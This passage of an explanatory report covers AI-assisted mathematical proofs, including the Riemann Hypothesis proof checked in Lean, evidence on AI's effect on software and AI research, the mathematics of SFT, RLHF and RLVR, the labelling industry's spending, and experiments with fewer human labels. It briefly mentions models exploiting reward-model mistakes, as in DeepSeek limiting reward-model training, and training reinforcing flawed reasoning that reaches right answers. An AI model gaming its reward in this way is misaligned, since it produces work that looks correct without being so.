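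About 42% of the main results, or roughly 156, come with a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the statements in Lean matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the faults, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

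At the end of November, more than half of the results still had no Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The Hodge result has already simplified number theorist Dongryul Kim's work, but nobody has checked it and he doubts anyone understands it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

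The 372 published results amount to 9% of the 4,000 problems, but this isn't the model's success rate. Some of the published proofs may be wrong, and the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI thought too minor to publish. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test, which avoids this difficulty because Epoch fixed the list of unsolved conjectures before testing the models. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Astra is weaker than the unreleased model and the problems differ, but only Epoch's result shows how often a model failed on a list its developer did not choose.

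### Yang–Mills theory and the Riemann Hypothesis

On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another Millennium problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The problem requires a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and a proof that it predicts no massless particles, and OpenAI claimed only the first. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, checked whether the Lean code addressed the right problem and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. The committee published the code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members do not claim to understand fully.

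The Riemann Hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he found with Anthropic's model Claude. He chose the problem and the general approach, extending a method that worked in a simpler setting. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced" him. One step needed a chain of transformations to control a sum over the powers of primes up to a number X, and Claude proposed a chain of length √X. Alpöge says he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out.

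His proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for anyone to read. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that its final theorem was the one in Mathlib, which rules out a correct proof of the wrong statement. Several independently written checkers then went through every logical step. Two of these come with mathematical proofs that they cannot accept a false argument.

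*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors. On 25 November a team from Anthropic, again working with Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version passed the same kinds of check. Explaining the proof will take longer. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of AI, reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses in ordinary mathematical terms but does not prove them. The Clay Institute considers a prize only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

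Selection is less of a concern here than with the October manuscripts. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi argues that sceptics could previously ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it, but that people had named this one in advance as a warning sign of very powerful AI. Few people expected a solution so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

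### What a single proof can refute

A single success is enough to refute the claim that language models can never do a certain thing. The Riemann proof refutes the claim that a language model can contribute nothing important to mathematics beyond what people already know. Anthropic may have left many failed attempts unreported, but that would not make the proof less correct. Anyone with enough computing power can run the checkers to confirm that it is correct, without having to trust Anthropic.

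The checkers cannot establish who had the ideas. The claim might still hold if Alpöge had supplied all the important ones. He admits that he does not fully understand Claude's part, which is a good reason to think he did not supply them all, although he works for the company that makes Claude. The October results needed less guidance from people, but fewer outsiders have checked them.

The proof also helps to show what is wrong with LeCun's argument that errors compound. Suppose each line had a one-in-a-million chance of an error that nobody could correct. The chance of getting all 17 million lines right would be

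(1 − 0.000001)^17,000,000 ≈ 0.00000004,

or about one in 24 million. Long proofs are possible because Lean rejects a faulty step and the model can try again. A model planning a merger or treating a patient has no comparable checker, so the proof says little about whether errors would compound there. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

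### An enzyme system

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and it can be harder to tell what a model contributed. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts can be true if Claude added something to what the group knew. But by the group's account, people had identified the system as worth studying and worked on it for years before Claude became involved. A dated record of what they gave Claude and what it suggested would help settle how much credit it deserves. Other laboratories would also have to test whether the enzymes work as described. Until both questions are settled, the case is much better evidence that Claude is a useful research assistant than that it makes discoveries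 by itself.

### Software developers

Companies have used language models for programming more than for almost any other skilled work, and researchers can measure the effect by comparing work done with and without them. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer on those tasks, yet afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. People's impressions of how much AI helps them are therefore weak evidence.

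The models in that trial are long out of date. In February 2026, METR described a follow-up which estimated that AI cut the time needed by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates were also consistent with no effect. Some developers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they did not want to work without AI, so the follow-up probably missed some of the work where AI helped most. METR thought the true speed-up was likely to be larger.

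Measures of output can mislead in the opposite direction. He et al. (2026) found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, doubled. But a developer can split one change into two requests, and somebody still has to review them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found, according to a summary by MIT Sloan, that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Writing code is only one step in producing software. When it gets faster, developers may spend more time on review, testing and deciding what to build, or write code that few people want.

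### AI research

AI companies also use their models to develop new models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to estimate how much of it Claude led. If those models overestimate Claude's share, the figure is too high, and outsiders cannot check it without Anthropic's internal records.

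Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. The two findings are compatible. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, all the work happens in sequence, and Claude does its share instantly. The remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so the pace would rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35.

Even under this generous assumption about Claude's speed, research would go only 35% faster. Doubling the pace would require halving the total time. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because real research involves many tasks at once and experiments often wait for computing power.

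An agent can also lead a piece of work without producing good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and co-authors (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may favour their own way of answering it. However, these judges had no product to promote, unlike a company rating its own model, and they knew the subject well enough to find faults that an automatic test would miss.

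## How human labels train a model, and how much labelling is bought

A model's results show what it can do, but not how much of its skill came from human labelling. The mathematics of post-training shows how a label changes a model, while financial documents and news reports give a rough idea of how much labelling developers buy.

### Imitating example answers

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the training program goes through an example answer token by token. It adds up a penalty, called the loss, which is larger when the model gave the example's next token a low probability:

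loss = −Σ log p(next token of the example, given the request and the tokens so far).

Suppose the example answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" begins with "Canberra", and the base model gives that token a probability of 10%. The loss for the token is −log(0.1), or about 2.3. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If the probability rises to 50%, the loss falls to about 0.7. Other continuations become less likely, because the probabilities add up to 100%.

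This base model already had the fact in its weights, and training mainly made the model more likely to state it. SFT can also teach new facts, but a few thousand examples contain very few facts compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. The loss also treats the example as the only right answer, so a better answer in different words earns no credit, and the model learns to imitate the labeller's mistakes.

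### Turning preferences into rewards

Annotators who compare two answers say only which one they prefer, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the rating system for chess players. It gives every answer a reward, r, and assumes that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The predicted chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its loss, which is −log of the chance it gave to the annotator's actual choice. If annotators choose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the loss is lowest when A's reward is 1 higher than B's. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward would not change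 the predictions.

Disagreement between annotators weakens the signal. If they choose the better answer only 55% of the time, the best-fitting difference is 0.2.

### The penalty for drifting

The next step trains the language model to earn high rewards. Pursuing reward alone would be risky, because the reward model learned from answers that resemble the starting model's, and its scores for very different text may be meaningless. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise the average of

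r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Here y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives it, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

If the starting model gives two answers equally often and one has a reward 1 higher, a β of 0.5 makes the higher-reward answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. A β of 0.1 makes it about 22,000 times as likely, so even a small error by the reward model could have a large effect.

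The result also depends on how likely each answer was before training. If one answer starts out a million times rarer than another, it needs a reward about 6.9 higher to become equally likely when β is 0.5. When β is 0.02, a difference of less than 0.3 would be enough in principle. But the model learns from answers it writes, and it would hardly ever write the rare one. RLHF is therefore much better at making a model choose among things it already does than at teaching it a skill it never shows.

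Direct preference optimization, the variant without a reward model, rearranges the same solution to express an answer's reward as β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) plus a constant. Substituting this into the preference formula cancels the constant, so the loss depends only on the two models' probabilities and the annotators' choices.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this sequence to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors did most of the labelling. The SFT data had about 13,000 requests with example answers. The reward model's data had about 33,000 requests, and for each one a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 requests, for which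 the reward model supplied all the scores.

Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight version of InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. They preferred the answers of the 175-billion-weight version to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it. For the largest model, SFT and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3.

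The small model was better than the large one at giving people what they asked for, which GPT-3 had not been trained to do, but it did not have more knowledge. When the researchers put worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, the share of comparisons that InstructGPT won fell from 85% to 71%, so prompting could produce some of the missing behaviour without new labels. Labellers also agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that a modest amount of labelling can make a base model far more useful, but today's developers buy labels for much harder work than following instructions.

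### Eight attempts at one problem

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program's verdict replaces the reward model's score. One common method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts with each other:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages. In the simplest version, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training can strengthen bad reasoning that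 happens to end in the right answer.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens about 10% of the time when the model's success rate on the problem is 25%, and 92% of the time when it is 1% or 99%. A problem that was very useful for training last year's model may therefore be almost useless for this year's, so developers need a continuing supply of hard problems that the model can sometimes solve.

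### The people behind the checks

Mathematicians write many of those problems. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes platforms that advertise $50 an hour for the work, but half of the assigned tasks are reviews of other people's problems, which pay $25 an hour. A mathematician who spends an hour on a problem gets nothing for it if the model quickly finds the answer.

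Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that in other fields, software engineers build the environment, while doctors, lawyers or finance professionals design the tasks, write the expected solutions, specify what earns a reward and sometimes grade the model's answers. The professionals' contracts typically last at least three months. Other suppliers copy websites such as DoorDash so that agents can practise on them. Kourabi and Patel put the usual price at about $20,000 per site and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 300 sites would cost $6 million, but a developer can reuse the copies for later models.

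*Feeding the machine*, a Verge article by Dzieza and Field (2025), reports that people often spend 10 hours or more refining a single rubric, which may have over a dozen criteria. In a medical example from OpenAI, the user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, and the model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR. The rubric has 16 further criteria. People in the data industry told Dzieza and Field that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. These sources sell rubrics or work for those who do, so they may overstate demand. At 10 hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, or about 500 people working full-time for a year.

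Software tasks need less new human work, because programmers have already left a public record of faults and repairs. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated process that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. A language model wrote the installation instructions for each project. A program then kept a task only if at least one test failed before the programmer's repair, all the failing tests passed afterwards, and the repair broke nothing that had worked. About 21,000 tasks, or 5%, passed every filter. Another process, SWE-smith, has a model add faults to working code.

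DeepSeek trained one of its models on 24,667 tasks taken from GitHub. Programmers wrote the original code and tests for such tasks mostly to make their software work, so an AI developer using RLVR can draw on a great deal of human work while buying very little of it. It is harder to train a model to write legal briefs this way, because the public record seldom includes a test that a brief has to pass.

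### From crowds to professionals

Labelling used to be mostly simple work done by large crowds. In the early 2010s, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk earned pennies for labelling pictures of cats and dogs. Later, Scale AI had hundreds of thousands of people around the world drawing boxes around stop signs and traffic cones for self-driving cars, among other tasks. Scale AI reports totals of 15 billion human decisions and $1 billion paid to contributors. If both figures cover the same work, the average payment was about 7 cents per decision. By comparison, a rubric that takes 10 hours to write at $50 an hour costs $500.

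Chatbots increased the demand for expert labellers, because judging medical advice takes medical training, whereas almost anyone can recognise a stop sign. Dzieza and Field report that Surge AI, which paid around $30 an hour and recruited more selectively, overtook Scale in revenue in 2024. Mercor, founded in 2023 as an automated staffing agency, entered the business after Scale asked it for 1,200 software engineers. One supplier had received a request for woodworking, but the fields most in demand by late 2025 were software engineering, finance and consulting, where the work is valuable and a grader can check at least some of it.

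The training method has changed as well. In February 2026, Scale's Chetan Rane told Kantrowitz that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Developers still seem to buy ratings too. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, told Dzieza and Field that demand for the older kinds of data was still growing, and he called the old and new kinds almost complementary.

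### What developers spend

The best public figures on how much labelling is bought come from the companies that supply the labour. One of them, Mercor, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies 2025 revenue of about $360 million. About 91% of the half-year's revenue, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

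CNA (2026) reported that Mercor raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier. A valuation reflects what investors expect Mercor to earn in future, so it is weak evidence of how much labelling developers buy now.

Two of Mercor's competitors have also grown quickly. The figures below are annualised, which usually means one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so they exceed actual yearly revenue when a company is growing.

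| Company | Earlier annualised gross revenue | Later annualised gross revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $1 billion (early 2026) | $2 billion (June 2026) | Outlook Business |
| Handshake | $550 million (January 2026) | Nearly $1 billion (later in 2026) | The Information |
| Micro1 | $100 million (about eight months earlier) | $500 million (August 2026) | Inc. Russia, relaying TechCrunch |

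Gross revenue is close to what customers pay, but the supplier does not keep all of it. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* cites a Bloomberg report that contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor bills, and that Mercor pays them more than $4 million a day. The contractors' share is more relevant for estimating the amount of human work.

Nobody has a reliable total for the industry. Dzieza and Field found only rough estimates from investors and insiders of over $10 billion in 2025, most of it from about five companies. Public revenue figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to much less. Scale reportedly expected $2 billion for 2025, Surge took in more than $1 billion in 2024, and Mercor took in about $360 million in 2025. Smaller suppliers, developers' own labelling teams and growth at Surge could make up some of the difference, but the estimates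 may also be too high.

Developers buy in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen makers of RL environments and encourages competition among them to keep prices down. They think OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more overall, and report that it is building its own labelling team. Google can draw on records of how people use its products. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge also sells to the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is seeking Chinese clients. Much of this comes from analysts' contacts rather than published accounts. Kourabi and Patel's figure for Scale's 2024 revenue, over $1.4 billion, is well above the $870 million that news organisations reported.

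### Does human data cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as training computation in 2024. They added up the revenues of major labelling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, and divided the total by the estimated cost of the computation used to train leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

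The two totals do not cover the same activity. The labelling total includes work for every customer, whether or not it contributed to one of these models. The computing total includes only the final training run of each model, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge, and leaves out the experiments and failed attempts that came before. If a share f of the labelling revenue came from work on these models, and final runs made up a share s of the computation used to develop them, the ratio would become

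3.1 × f × s.

Even if all the labelling was for these models, it would cost more than the full computation only if final runs made up more than 32% of the computing cost. If final runs made up 70% of that cost and 25% of the labelling was for these models, that labelling would cost about half as much as the computation. These two percentages are only illustrative, since developers don't publish the real ones. Including labelling by developers' own staff, which vendors' revenue excludes, would raise the labelling cost.

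Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, but this figure is a poor guide to the growth of the whole market. They attribute it largely to Mercor, whose annualised revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million. If total costs had grown 88-fold, the industry's revenue in 2023 would have been little more than $20 million, which is not credible because the industry already included Scale.

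Their case studies avoid the problem of matching an industry to a set of models. The Chinese model MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 training samples and $500,000 of computation for reinforcement learning. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. That ratio depends almost entirely on the assumed price. The two costs would be equal at $3.57 per sample, and the real average could be below that if MiniMax took most samples from existing collections or generated them with a program. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, the costs would be equal at 60 cents per sample, because the computation for training on its 600 samples cost $360. These comparisons exclude the cost of pretraining the models.

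Commissioning expert data could quite plausibly cost more than the computation to train on it, but the evidence does not show that developers spend more on people than on computing overall. Inc. Russia reports that some researchers think data spending could match computing spending in future, which suggests they do not think it has yet. Reinforcement learning also raises both costs, and Rane says it needs much more computation than earlier methods.

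### Harder work for the teachers

As models improve, experts find it harder to write problems that models fail. The Information reported this in 2025 under the headline *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*. An expert who was helping to train OpenAI's o3 could think of three or four linguistics tasks a week that the model could not do. With GPT-5, he managed only one or two.

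He is only one person, and developers have replaced GPT-5 several times since. But the formula for RLVR predicts the same problem in any field where a model's success rate approaches 100%. Ratings have a similar problem, because an annotator who can't tell which of two answers is better gives the reward model nothing to learn from.

So far this has not reduced developers' spending. Mercor's revenue rose sharply in the year after the report. Its chief executive claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable, though he has an obvious interest in that being true. Developers could be spending more because they are buying more tasks in new fields, or because they are paying more for each task in fields where models have nearly caught up with the experts. Experts can also move to longer tasks,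 where models still make mistakes, or check solutions that they could not have found themselves. The linguist may therefore have run out of short questions while still having more to teach.

### Spending and skill

Revenue figures are good evidence that developers think human work is worth buying, but not of how much that work improves a model. Some of the money pays for tests, which measure a model without training it. Micro1 can sell the same dataset to several customers, so its revenue may count one piece of work more than once. Inc. Russia also reports that some of that data comes from automated systems.

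Paid labelling can also produce bad labels. A contractor who worked for a leading developer told Bianet that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when people ran over. She also said that the number of workers tripled and the rubrics kept changing. Her account does not show how good the labels were, but rushed workers whose instructions keep changing are likely to make more mistakes.

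Comparing spending and performance across skills would not solve the problem. Developers probably buy the most labels for skills where their models are weak and customers are willing to pay. Heavy spending could therefore coincide with poor performance even if every label helped, much as the sickest patients often receive the most medicine.

Progress after pretraining does not measure the effect of labels either. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came from post-training. But over that period OpenAI also used far more computation for reinforcement learning, and some of the practice tasks may have come from existing text or from other models. Separating these causes requires experiments that change only the labels.

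## Experiments that reduce or remove human labels

If a skill comes from human labels, a model trained without those labels should lack it. Several research groups have tested this by removing some of the human input and comparing the results with those of ordinary training. Their experiments range from using fewer example answers to using no labels from outside the model.

### Fewer example answers

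In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model from Meta on only 1,000 requests with good answers, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, where people had written them for other purposes. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and adapted the last 50 from an existing collection.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new requests with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In a separate test on a smaller model, filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

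Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it a style and format for answering. But LIMA lost 57% of its comparisons with GPT-4. The test also used ordinary chatbot requests, such as parenting advice and recipes, so it could not show whether 1,000 examples would be enough for difficult mathematics.

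In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) prompted base models with general instructions and three handwritten example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all, without changing the models' weights. AI graders scored the answers to 1,000 requests on a scale of 1 to 5. With this prompt, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, while Mistral's own fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. The weaker base model Llama-2-7b averaged 4.33, slightly below the 4.47 of its version trained with human feedback.

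They also compared tuned and untuned models token by token. The tuned model's token was also the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions, and was among its top three at 92.2%. The largest changes were mostly in words of style or caution, such as "However" and "cannot". This supports Zhou and colleagues' conclusion for ordinary conversation, although a single changed token can change the rest of the answer.

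The three examples also reflected more human feedback than their number suggests, because Lin and colleagues modelled the examples' style on ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI had shaped with many human ratings. Lin and colleagues accept that tasks such as coding and mathematics may still need further training. Both studies used models from 2023, so they are evidence about how base models become chatbots, not about how today's models learned to reason.

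Models can also write the requests used in training. *ALMA* (2024) started with 5,000 seed requests and repeatedly showed a base model a few of them as examples for writing a new one. This produced 100 million requests after duplicates were removed.

### AI ratings in place of human ones

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) replaced human ratings of harmfulness with ratings generated by a model. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using a short list of written principles, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the rewrites. Next, a model chose which of two answers better followed a principle, and Anthropic used these choices to train the reward model. People still wrote the principles and rated the answers for helpfulness.

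Google researchers tested the substitution more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained one model to summarise text using AI ratings and another using human ratings, then had human judges compare each model's summaries with those of a model that had only supervised fine-tuning. The judges preferred the summaries from the model trained on AI ratings 71% of the time, and those from the model trained on human ratings 73% of the time. For this task, AI ratings were nearly as useful as human ones.

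One reason may be that people often disagree with each other. In Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, and crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time. However, GPT-4 had itself learned from human ratings, so using it as a judge saves the cost of new labels but still relies on earlier ones.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same substitution in a large commercial project. DeepSeek used its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge pairs of answers to general requests. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers chosen at random, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner to train a reward model. It used this model's rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer use could teach R1 to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

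### Reasoning without example answers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without example answers or demonstrations of how to reason. It applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards directly to the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. A program rewarded correct final answers and the required format. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, so the full 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts.

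The main test was AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. (The paper's first version gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) repeats the lower figure.) The model also began to write much longer chains of thought, check its work and try other approaches. At one stage it suddenly used the word "wait" far more often.

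This is strong evidence that a model can learn to solve competition problems without human examples of reasoning in post-training. It does not show that reinforcement learning created the moments of reconsideration, because *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already showed them before any such training. That model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero may therefore have benefited indirectly from labels that OpenAI had bought.

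R1-Zero also mixed Chinese and English in the same chain of thought, produced reasoning that was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore added examples back to the training to make R1. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The first stage of R1's training used thousands of these examples.

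| Test | R1-Zero | After the first examples | After reinforcement learning on reasoning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| IF-Eval (following exact instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of chatbot answers) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |

The examples made the model much better at following instructions and worse at mathematics. The final R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME but more than three times as high on AlpacaEval. The later stages used about 800,000 example answers, most of them generated by models, and more reinforcement learning, so the table does not isolate the effect of human labels. It still suggests that R1-Zero's approach gave DeepSeek most of the mathematical skill it wanted but little of the conversational skill.

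R1-Zero still needed problems written by people and a way to check the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, along with problems in programming, science and logic. Much of this text had been written for other purposes, so DeepSeek did not have to pay people to write it. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check automatically. For tasks with no reliable check, it had human annotators create examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

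Developers can also train other models on a strong reasoning model's answers, a process called distillation. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that a 32-billion-weight model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while one of the same size trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. The smaller model still benefited greatly from good examples, but another model could supply them.

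### No human problems, and no outside labels

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) also removed the human-written practice problems. The model invents small programming tasks and then tries to solve them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python runs the code and checks the answer.

The model also receives a reward for inventing useful tasks. The reward is zero if every attempt at the task fails or every attempt succeeds. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the success rate, so a task solved in a quarter of attempts gives a reward of 0.75. This keeps the tasks difficult but solvable as the model improves.

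A 7-billion-weight coding model from Alibaba gained about 10 percentage points on average across mathematics and programming tests. It slightly outperformed similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. A Llama model gained only about 3 points, so the method depended heavily on what the base model could already do. The researchers also chose only kinds of task that Python could check.

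*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) went further by removing outside answers and checks. The researchers started with questions and proposed answers, with no indication of which answers were correct. They searched for a set of labels in which the model could predict each label from the others and no labels contradicted one another. For example, two different answers to the same sum could not both be labelled correct. They then fine-tuned the model on its own labels.

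On tests that included checking school mathematics and recognising common misconceptions, the method worked about as well as training on correct labels and better than training on labels from crowd workers. But it can only draw out a distinction the model already makes. It failed when the researchers tested it on an arbitrary preference for poems that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the poems indicated that preference.

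### What many attempts can reveal

These experiments raise the question of whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use abilities from pretraining more reliably. Researchers often investigate this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in 256 attempts about 99% of the time. If tested only once, the model would usually appear unable to solve the problem, even though it has an ability that it seldom uses.

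Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on one attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves seven of them 90% of the time and never solves the other three. Its average score on one attempt rises from 2% to 63%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 70%. A user would prefer the trained model, even though it can solve fewer of the problems.

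Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested several families of open models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the practice problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

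The base models were also likely to write the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues measured this by calculating the probability that the base model assigned to each token of a trained model's answer, although they did so for only two problems. They conclude that reinforcement learning made the models better at choosing among solutions the base models could already produce, but did not add new ones. In contrast, a distilled model, which was trained on a stronger model's answers, did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

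### Lucky answers and correct reasoning

A base model may get a right answer by luck, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. On AIME, 1,024 random guesses of whole numbers from 0 to 999 would include the right answer to a given problem about 64% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the chain of thought were correct. An 8-billion-weight model judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand. Under this stricter rule, the trained model scored higher than its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

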